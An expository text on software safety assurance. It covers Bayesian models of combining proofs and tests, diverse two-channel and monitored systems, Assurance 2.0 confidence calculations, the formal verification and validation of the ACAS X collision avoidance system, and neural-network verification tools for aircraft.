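| Correct | Perfect | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct | Imperfect | 4,000 | 0 |
| Wrong | Perfect | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong | Imperfect | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Of the 6,000 systems that pass the proof, 589 (37% of the last group) miss the target. The doubt after the proof alone is therefore 589 / 6,000 = 0.098.

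Now add the tests. Suppose first that the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong. The share of the 1,600 imperfect systems that pass all 4,602 tests is

999 / (999 + 4,602) = 0.178

which is about 285 systems. These are mostly the better ones, and the share of them that miss the target is only 0.999^5,601, or 0.37%. That is about one system. In total, 4,000 + 400 + 285 = 4,685 systems pass both the proof and the tests, so the doubt is about 1.05 / 4,685 = 0.00022.

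Suppose instead that the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is wrong. Then all 1,600 imperfect systems also pass the tests, and the doubt stays at 0.098. The same 4,602 tests can therefore reduce the doubt by a factor of more than 400 or not at all, depending on whether the people who judged the results shared the mistake in the specification. The oracle's error rate when the specification is correct makes no difference here, because the proof has already removed every imperfect system from that group.

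### Proof alone, tests alone and both

Littlewood and Wright then allow for the proof being wrong even when the specification is correct. The table shows how much doubt remains in four of their examples. The column for doubt before any evidence follows from the same assumptions.

| Specification correct | Oracle correct | Both wrong | No evidence | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
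| 65% | 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In the top row, the proof and the tests each leave a doubt of 0.12 on their own, and together they leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, about a third of the correct figure, because each 0.12 already includes the assessor's initial belief that about 80% of such systems meet the target, and multiplying counts that belief twice.

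Even the doubt of 0.045 depends on a favourable assumption, that errors in the specification and the oracle are negatively associated. Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive, but the probabilities they list make it negative. The oracle is correct in 71% of the cases where the specification is wrong and in only 38% of the cases where the specification is right, so the tests tend to work where the proof does not. If the two kinds of error were independent, the same formula would give a doubt of 0.069, and if they were equally strongly but positively associated, it would give 0.091. An assessor could hope for a negative association if someone had designed the tests to make up for known weaknesses in the proof, a possibility that Bloomfield and Littlewood had raised.

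In the second row, the proof adds much less, reducing the doubt left by the tests from 0.074 to 0.062. About 94% of the remaining doubt comes from the one-in-ten chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, in which case neither the proof nor the tests can reject anything. If the tests went on forever without a failure, the doubt would rise slightly, to 0.065, because a longer run gradually rules out systems that fail rarely enough to meet the target, while every system with a wrong oracle continues to pass. Someone with these beliefs would gain more by checking the specification again or basing the oracle on a separate source than by running more tests.

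### How a successful proof can lower confidence

Suppose the beliefs in the second row still hold, but the specification and the oracle are either both right or both wrong. Both are right for 8,000 of 10,000 systems and wrong for the other 2,000. When the specification is correct, the proof fails for 10% of perfect systems and succeeds for 10% of imperfect ones.

| | Pass the tests | Pass the tests and the proof |
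|---|---|---|
| Both right, perfect system | 4,000 | 3,600 |
| Both right, imperfect system | 713 | 71 |
| Both wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,713 | 5,671 |
| Systems that miss the target | 592 | 589 |
| Doubt | 0.088 | 0.104 |

The successful proof raises the doubt from 0.088 to 0.104. The tests had already caught nearly all the bad systems with a correct specification, so all but two or three of the 1,042 systems that fail the proof meet the target. The 589 bad systems with a wrong specification all pass the proof. Passing is therefore slight evidence that the specification is wrong, and raises the chance of that from 30% to 35%.

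Littlewood and Wright noticed this effect where errors were very strongly associated, perhaps implausibly so, and then searched by computer for more extreme cases. In one, the assessor began with 80% confidence. A proof alone raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests alone raised it to 99.96%. With both, confidence was only 96.7%, so adding the proof to the test results raised the assessor's doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

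In another case, a proof on its own reduced confidence from 99.97% to 77%. This assessor was almost certain that the specification was correct, but believed that hardly any system was perfect. Of a million such systems, 999,716 would have a correct specification, but only about 955 of those would pass the proof, because the rest would have small faults or be rejected by mistake. All 284 systems with a wrong specification would pass, so they would make up 23% of the systems that passed.

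Failure-free tests can also lower confidence. In one example, 17,921 of them reduced it from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long run made the assessor suspect the oracle. But Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding tests to a proof lowered confidence when each had raised it alone. They suspect that their model rules this out. If the claim is that the system is perfect, they can prove that failure-free tests never lower confidence, because a perfect system always passes and the tests can only rule out imperfect ones.

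It is not clear whether this effect occurs in practice. Littlewood and Wright found some of the beliefs in their extreme cases unrealistic, such as near certainty that a specification is correct. They describe their results as "largely neutral" on how often experts judging real systems would meet the effect. They think the pessimistic rule about wrong specifications exaggerates the effect, but that a milder rule could still produce it. Cohn's work on the VIPER microprocessor supports a milder rule, because it exposed mistakes in the specifications themselves. However, some of Philipp's encryption code passed every proof obligation despite a serious fault.

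Littlewood and Wright did not expect these results when they built the model, even though it has only a few variables. They warn that someone who just enters numbers into a software tool for Bayesian networks will get a single answer and may never notice such effects.

### A tested channel with a possibly perfect backup

A proof and tests can also support claims about different parts of a system. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a design inspired by Sizewell B, where either of two protection channels can shut down the reactor. Channel A is complex, so its developers can claim only that it fails rarely, and they support that claim mainly with tests. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning it would never cause a critical failure however long it ran. Its developers support this with a proof, tests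 and close scrutiny of the design.

If both channels merely failed rarely, nobody could safely multiply their failure probabilities, because a demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that channel B is imperfect, instead of how often it fails:

1. The system can fail only if channel A fails and channel B is imperfect.
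2. In the worst case, an imperfect channel B fails every time channel A does.
3. Channel B is either perfect or not, whatever the demand. If both probabilities are known, a failure of A on one demand therefore says nothing about whether B is perfect.
4. The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

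In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may be linked. If channel A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that the channels share a fault, and assume that the system always fails if they do:

probability of failure on demand ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

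Here *P*_A is the probability that channel A fails on a demand and *P*_B is the probability that channel B is imperfect, in both cases if there is no shared fault. Suppose *C* is 1 in 100,000, *P*_A is 1 in 1,000 and *P*_B is 1 in 100. Then the bound is

0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Channel A alone would fail once in 1,000, so a backup that the assessor is only 99% sure is perfect makes the system about 50 times better.

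The probability of a shared fault, *C*, soon limits how low the bound can go. If *P*_A and *P*_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby thought a much smaller *C* might be defensible, but they chose 1 in 100,000 partly because British nuclear assessors recommend that limit for common faults, and partly to cover any other link between the two estimates.

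A proof that channel B meets its specification does not make *P*_B zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for well-verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience estimating such a probability. For assessors who can give only confidence levels, they cite Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo's rule to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the chance of B being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect".

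Littlewood and Rushby apply similar reasoning to monitors, which are simple programs that check whether a complex system breaks a safety rule and raise an alarm if it does. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect can make undetected failures up to 1,000 times rarer, except for those caused by equipment it shares with the main system, such as sensors. But the monitor may also raise false alarms, and how well it protects the system depends on how good its safety rule is.

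On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled several times. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

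Designers who try to prevent false alarms can cause a system to miss real faults. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as healthy, even though it could no longer send commands to the pumps.

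### The case against a single number

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can express how much confidence a safety case deserves. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and judging such cases. They ask assessors to look at a case in three ways:

- **Positive:** Does the argument hold as a piece of logic, and is the evidence strong enough to support its claims? The logical part has a yes-or-no answer.
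- **Negative:** What objections have people raised, and how did the developers answer them? Bloomfield and Rushby call these objections "defeaters" and want a record of each one, partly to guard against developers who look only for support.
- **Residual doubts:** Which doubts remain, how likely are they to matter, and how bad could the consequences be? A system might be able to withstand two faults, for instance, but there is always some chance of a third.

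The work is finished when the assessors believe that no credible new information would change the decision. They then write a statement explaining how they understand the system and why they reached their verdict. They use calculated probabilities only as support, and only in cases that have already passed the logical test.

One reason for this order is that a calculation can hide a broken argument. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques. The techniques' inventors had mostly illustrated them with a single plausible example. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to several of these examples and got implausible results. In one, a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut the confidence in that list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated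 confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. They found little evidence that any of the techniques was trustworthy, and concluded that all needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

Leaving out numbers also has risks. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions that the American planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. It contrasts this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers trusted precise risk estimates over their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

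### Newer ways to calculate confidence

In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a new way to calculate confidence. They had previously multiplied the confidence in each part of an argument, or added up the doubts, at every step. Both calculations gave very low results for large arguments, and they no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its claims are related. Suppose a step has three supporting claims, and the assessor's confidence in them is 90%, 85% and 80%:

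| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they may overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
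| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three figures can therefore justify anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the assessor has to defend the choice of formula as well as the figures.

Bloomfield and Rushby take one example from Barrett and colleagues, who considered a claim that a frontier AI developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, update the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more. Barrett and colleagues' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so adding them leaves no confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby read the three figures as already allowing for each step's dependence on the one before, so they multiply them and get about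 22%.

To combine tests with another, independent kind of analysis, the method multiplies the doubts left by each. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code and static analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%. The method then multiplies this by the assessor's confidence that the two analyses are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the method gives no credit for the case where the two analyses overlap. An assessor who doubts that they are independent can instead use the higher of the two original figures, 95%.

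Multiplying the doubts gave 0.014 instead of 0.045 in Littlewood and Wright's example. Where claims have complex links, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, citing Littlewood and Wright's model of proof and testing as an example. Someone has to design the network for each case, because the safety argument does not record how its claims depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted the model for their own example and admit that they invented its probabilities. They consider the relationships between the numbers more important than the exact values, since an assessor can change one number and see how the others change. In their example, the test oracle was the weak point, and confidence improved when the assessors first checked that the specification was clear enough to test against.

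## ACAS X: a proof of part of an aircraft collision avoidance system

In the cases so far, engineers wrote the software's rules and could prove that a program obeyed them. ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of imminent collisions, takes its advice from a table of scores that a computer calculated by optimisation. The FAA paid for a proof about this table while developing the system. The proof covered only simple encounters, but it exposed faults in the table. The FAA relied on simulations, flight tests and an industry standard when it approved ACAS X.

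### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which entered service in 1993. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, using rules that engineers wrote. The FAA wanted ACAS X to replace it, cope with busier skies and give fewer unnecessary alerts. Its versions include ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu lookup tables into neural networks.

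ACAS X issues similar instructions, called advisories. To find the best one for each situation, its developers modelled how likely two aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. They set a large penalty for a near collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty for each advisory, because alerts disrupt pilots.

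Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 5 for an advisory. If the chance of a near collision is 1% without an advisory and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is 10 points without the advisory and 6 with it, so the system should issue it. If the chances are 0.2% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 2 and 5.2 points, so the system should stay silent, even though an advisory would make a near collision ten times less likely.

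An optimisation program did this kind of calculation over all possible futures and stored the resulting scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation every second and interpolates between the nearest entries. It may then adjust the scores for things the table leaves out, such as the ground or the advice given to another aircraft.

Tests that exercise every path through the program reveal little about ACAS X, because the code could look up a score correctly and the score could still lead to bad advice. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) call this kind of testing "hopelessly insufficient" for the system.

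A direct proof was also impractical. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the table divides the possible situations into 29,212,664 regions, each with its own interpolation. And the most obvious theorem, that ACAS X always prevents a near collision, is false. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and already too close, no advisory can separate them in time.

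### A proof in three steps

Jeannin's team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, therefore proved something about the advice itself and then compared the table with it:

1. For each advisory, they defined a safe region, which is the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory should prevent a near collision.
2. They proved in KeYmaera, a theorem prover, that it does prevent one under their assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave.
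3. They checked whether the table's advice at each grid point fell within the safe region for that advisory.

An example shows how a safe region works. An airliner is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Another aircraft, the intruder, is flying level towards it, 200 feet lower and 7,500 feet ahead. They are closing at 1,000 feet per second, so they will be within 500 feet horizontally between 7 and 8 seconds from now. If the airliner keeps descending, it will be 25 feet above the intruder after 7 seconds and at the same altitude after 8.

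ACAS X tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that a pilot who complies accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, which is about 8 feet per second squared. At exactly that rate, the airliner takes 6.2 seconds to change from descending to climbing at 25 feet per second. From then on, its height after *t* seconds, relative to where it started, is

height = 25*t* − 155 feet

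After 7 seconds the airliner is 20 feet above its starting height and so 220 feet above the intruder. A pilot who climbs harder will be even higher, so this one path is enough to show that every permitted response is safe. At this distance and closing speed, the safe region contains every level-flying intruder that starts more than 80 feet below the airliner.

The result changes if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react. During the delay, the model even allows the pilot to steepen the descent, with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity:

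| Pilot's response | Airliner's position after 7 seconds | After 8 seconds | Near collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advisory | 25 feet above the intruder | Level with it | Yes |
| Climbs at once | 220 feet above | 245 feet above | No |
| Descends steadily for 3 seconds, then climbs | 89 feet above | 101 feet above | Yes |
| Steepens the descent for 3 seconds, then climbs | 88 feet below | 109 feet below | Yes |

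With a 3-second delay, the advisory is therefore unsafe. No other advisory would be safe either, because the steepest descent that ACAS X can order at first is 1,500 feet per minute, and the airliner is already descending at that rate.

To cover every such encounter at once, the team modelled the aircraft as a hybrid system, one that combines separate decisions with continuous motion. In plain words, they proved this:

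```
if the intruder starts in the safe region of the first advisory,
then however many times these steps repeat:
    ACAS X keeps its advisory, or issues a new one
      whose safe region contains the intruder
    the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies
    both aircraft move according to the equations of motion
there is never a near collision
```

They defined each safe region in two ways. One definition refers to every future moment of the flight, which made the theorem easier to prove. The other gives the region's boundaries as explicit curves, so a computer can check a grid point with simple arithmetic instead of predicting the flight. They proved in KeYmaera that the definitions are equivalent.

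### What the comparison found

The team applied this check to run 13, then the latest version of the table. Its grid combines 187 angles and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 45 vertical separations, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, and 33 states of the current advisory. Multiplied together, these give 648,591,384,375 points. The computer checked them all twice, with different assumptions about how fast the pilot reacts:

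| Pilot's reaction | Safe, or beyond rescue by any advisory | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) |
| Immediate | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% figure includes situations where no advisory is safe, like the encounter above with a slow pilot, so it does not mean that the team proved 97.7% of the table safe. A point counts as a counterexample only if the table's advice is unsafe and a safe alternative exists. There are slightly more counterexamples when pilots react at once, probably because a faster pilot can escape from more situations, which leaves more points where a safe option exists and the table's advice could be unsafe.

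The percentages also can't be read as probabilities, because every grid point counts equally, however rarely aircraft get into the situation it represents, and the grid is finer where the danger is greater.

In one counterexample, the airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart and closing at only 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The airliner levels off about 155 feet above its starting height, and the intruder reaches that height about 21 seconds after the start, as the two aircraft meet.

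The main cause was that the table estimated horizontal timing inaccurately, so the developers began improving that part of the system. A proof that the software followed the table correctly would not have exposed this mistake.

### What the proof left out

The proof and the comparison both simplify the real system:

- **Sensor error:** The model assumes that ACAS X knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.
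- **Manoeuvres:** Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder never changes its vertical speed.
- **Other equipped aircraft:** The intruder has no collision avoidance system of its own, and there is only one intruder.
- **Score adjustments:** The comparison covers only the stored table, without the changes that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight.
- **Points between grid points:** The team checked the table's entries, but a real encounter almost always falls between them.

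The last gap matters because interpolation can produce advice that is not best at any nearby grid point. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one grid point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, A and B both score 5, so ACAS X would choose C, although it is best at neither point. The safe regions apply between the grid points, but the team still needed a practical way to check whole cells of the table.

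Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may also be false alarms. The comparison treats each advisory as if the pilot will follow it forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The model also assumes the worst about what a pilot does before reacting. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the method to accept an advisory that is not safe by itself if a later one can still correct it.

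The team discussed three ways of using the safe regions in ACAS X itself. The developers could penalise unsafe advisories during the optimisation, adjust their scores in flight, or add a final check that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one. The final check would offer the strongest guarantee, but only while the model's assumptions held, and it would need an extra component in the aircraft.

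### The evidence behind the FAA's approval

Near collisions are so rare that developers need simulations to measure how well a system prevents them. They use an encounter model, which generates dangerous encounters between aircraft in realistic proportions, rather than simulating random flights. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, reports results for 1.5 million encounters generated by a model based on radar data from across American airspace. With a prototype of ACAS X, the risk of a near collision was 0.28% of the risk without any system, compared with 0.8% for TCAS. ACAS X also gave fewer alerts.

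These averages don't show what the remaining near collisions look like, and random simulation finds few of them. Lee's team developed adaptive stress testing to search for the most likely ways a near collision can happen. At each step of an ordinary simulation, random numbers determine events such as the pilots' next actions. In adaptive stress testing, a search program picks those numbers and learns which choices lead towards a near collision. It scores a run by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of its events, and rejects any run that ends safely. A near collision that requires three one-in-ten events therefore scores better than one that requires a single one-in-a-million event.

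The search doesn't require knowledge of how ACAS X works internally, so the team could run it on a compiled prototype from the FAA. They could also include encounters between two equipped aircraft or among three aircraft, which the proof left out. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) say in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that they did this work as part of the ACAS X validation team and reported the results to the developers. However, this kind of search cannot show that it has found every dangerous case.

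The system also had to work in real aircraft. RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2018), the minutes of a meeting of the group that wrote the standard for ACAS X, describes flight tests of run 14. The aircraft had 1,333 encounters in 392 flights lasting 642 hours. These revealed six possible problems with the logic, which the developers resolved in run 15. Even if there had been no problems, 1,333 representative encounters would support only a claim of less than one failure in 290 encounters, with 99% confidence. The flights were more useful for checking equipment and pilots' reactions than for measuring the risk of collision.

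At the same meeting, the committee sent the draft standard out for review with the description of the algorithms and a suite of tests. A table of performance measurements and a safety report from the FAA's programme office supported the draft. RTCA published the standard, DO-385, in October 2018, and EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) is the European equivalent. RTCA says manufacturers may depart from some requirements if they can show equivalent performance, but not from those that allow the systems in different aircraft to work together.

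The FAA's own requirements for the equipment, TSO-C219, are based on DO-385 and took effect on 28 February 2020. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, Maggard (2023) explains that the FAA classes a wrong or missing advisory as "hazardous", so manufacturers must develop the software to level B of DO-178C, the second strictest. The FAA allows such failures to be more frequent than usual for that level, because pilots and air traffic controllers also watch for other aircraft. By September 2023, American operating rules allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa, but no manufacturer had applied to have its equipment certified.

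Neither the 2018 minutes nor the FAA presentation mentions the proof. It may have influenced the approval indirectly, since the developers corrected faults it exposed and the team turned counterexamples into scenarios for stress tests. But there is no sign that the FAA gave it certification credit or dropped any other evidence because of it. The published comparison covered run 13, while the 2018 standard contained run 15. The safe regions apply to any version, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to learn how much of the run 15 table is safe.

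Stress testing had a more visible role. When the committee revised the standard, it kept one review comment open so that any changes from the final stress tests could be traced to the approval, according to minutes from RTCA (2023).

### Europe's validation and criticism of the simulations

EASA wanted an independent assessment. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, provided one, using simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. A simulation can cover so many hours because it skips the time when no other aircraft is near. The result therefore depends on the encounter model, which EUROCONTROL based on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data.

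In these simulations, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS when pilots followed its advice, and about 47% safer when one of the two pilots did not. It also issued about 60% fewer instructions to manoeuvre. TCAS did better in some cases, including encounters between two equipped aircraft at 5,000 to 13,500 feet. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) then proposed allowing airlines to use it, and a later EUROCONTROL guide lists it alongside TCAS in the European rules.

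Researchers at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR have questioned how such simulations treat sensor and pilot errors. In *Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems*, Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2020) complain that the report on the operational validation of ACAS Xa gives few details of how it modelled these errors. They also cite a study of recorded advisories in which pilots responded to only 56% of them.

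In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve identifies a flaw in both the American and the European validation. The analysts simulated each encounter with perfect altimeters, then added a random altitude error to the final distance between the aircraft. In reality, the error is present from the start and can change the system's advice. In one simulated encounter, ACAS Xa reversed its advice from descend to climb, and the aircraft missed each other by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, it sometimes told the same pilot to descend faster, which led to a near collision.

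Stroeve compared the two methods on sets of 50,000 encounters. This table shows how much the estimated probability of a near collision rose when the altitude errors were part of the simulation:

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive because its developers repeatedly tuned it using simulations that handled altitude errors in the simplified way. The results do not show that TCAS is safer overall. The encounters were not in the proportions found in real traffic, and in the same study ACAS Xa handled many encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed considerably better than TCAS when sensors and pilots behaved as expected. The pilots' behaviour mattered far more than the choice of system.

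In straight flight, with accurate sensors and pilots who responded normally, both systems prevented practically every near collision. The proof assumed the same conditions, except that its intruder had no collision avoidance system. Most of the risk in Stroeve's simulations came from slow or unresponsive pilots, manoeuvring aircraft and sensor errors. Stroeve wants regulators to test these conditions with different models from the ones the designers used, to expose any bias introduced by tuning.

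## Neural networks in aircraft

Engineers can check the ACAS X score table entry by entry, but the neural networks that researchers made from it for the drone version, ACAS Xu, have no entries to check. Tools can prove some facts about a network, but usually only for limited ranges of inputs. European guidance treats such proofs as optional, and both European and American regulators are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

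### Why a network breaks the chain from requirement to code

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. A training program, rather than a person, chooses the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples.

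Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this fails for neural networks. Much of the intended behaviour is in the training data instead of in written requirements, and engineers cannot link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Structural coverage also loses its value because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Developers need another way to look for unintended behaviour because gaps in coverage can no longer reveal missing requirements or unwanted code.

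### What a tool can prove about a network

The program that runs a trained network is ordinary code, which developers can verify in the usual way. Verifying that the weights produce acceptable outputs is harder. If the weights stay fixed after training, the network is a mathematical function, and a tool can try to prove statements about it.

One kind of statement sets bounds on the output: for every input in a given region, the output stays within stated limits. Another kind concerns stability. It says that small changes to an input *x* cannot change the output by more than a chosen amount *ε*:

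|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x*′ within a distance *δ* of *x*

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose the output *y* must never exceed 1.5. A tool that tracks ranges, as Dassault's did, calculates that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because it doesn't account for the fact that *a* and *b* cannot both be large at once. The tool therefore splits the input region in two. When *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is 0, and when *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is 0, so *y* is at most 1 in both halves. Together the halves cover every input, so the property holds.

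Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron of this type is either active or stuck at zero, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Tools avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter ranges and ruling out large groups at once.

### From ACAS Xu to current tools

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a proof tool called Reluplex and tried it on 45 neural networks made for ACAS Xu. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks, which researchers still use to compare tools. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. It produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the lowest score determines which advice is given.

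Katz's team wrote ten properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

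A similar check exposed a fault in a Boeing collision avoidance network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the network always turned away from an intruder that was flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, but did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

These properties concern a single piece of advice, but a network gives advice repeatedly during an encounter. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) therefore used proof tools to bound the network's outputs, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. It proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. With looser limits, some encounters were potentially unsafe. The proof of the ACAS X safe regions had depended on similar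 assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave.

Researchers have since applied verification tools to much larger networks. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (numbers set during training), and some of its tests allowed changes to all 150,528 values in an image. Other types of network are still hard to verify. One competing team contributed vision transformers, a more complex design, but gave them only two or three layers for this reason.

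Many of a smaller image classifier's answers remained unproved, even after training designed to make proofs easier. The classifier was correct on 83.5% of ordinary test images. For 66.0%, a leading tool proved that the answer would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The tool reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6% of the images. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% correct and 35.5% proved.

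The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, and an unfinished tool called Agate had 955. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by prompting an AI), came second and had none. DO-333 accepts only methods that never report a false property as true, so a developer seeking certification credit would have to deal with such errors. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that others can check, similar to the certificates in NASA's trial with Kind 2.

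### Rounding errors

Many of these tools model arithmetic with exact real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so its output may differ slightly from the one in the proof.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits could fail a requirement that 1,000 + 4 + 4 − 1,000 be greater than 5. The exact answer is 8, so a proof over real numbers succeeds. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, does the same with the next 4, and ends with 0. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,000 + 8 to 1,010 and ends with 10. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network performs a great many additions, and different processors may do them in different orders.

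Rounding has caused trouble in the competition itself, where earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when judging counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still scored, but its answer did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues admit that no rule of this kind can settle the closest cases, because their reference program also rounds.

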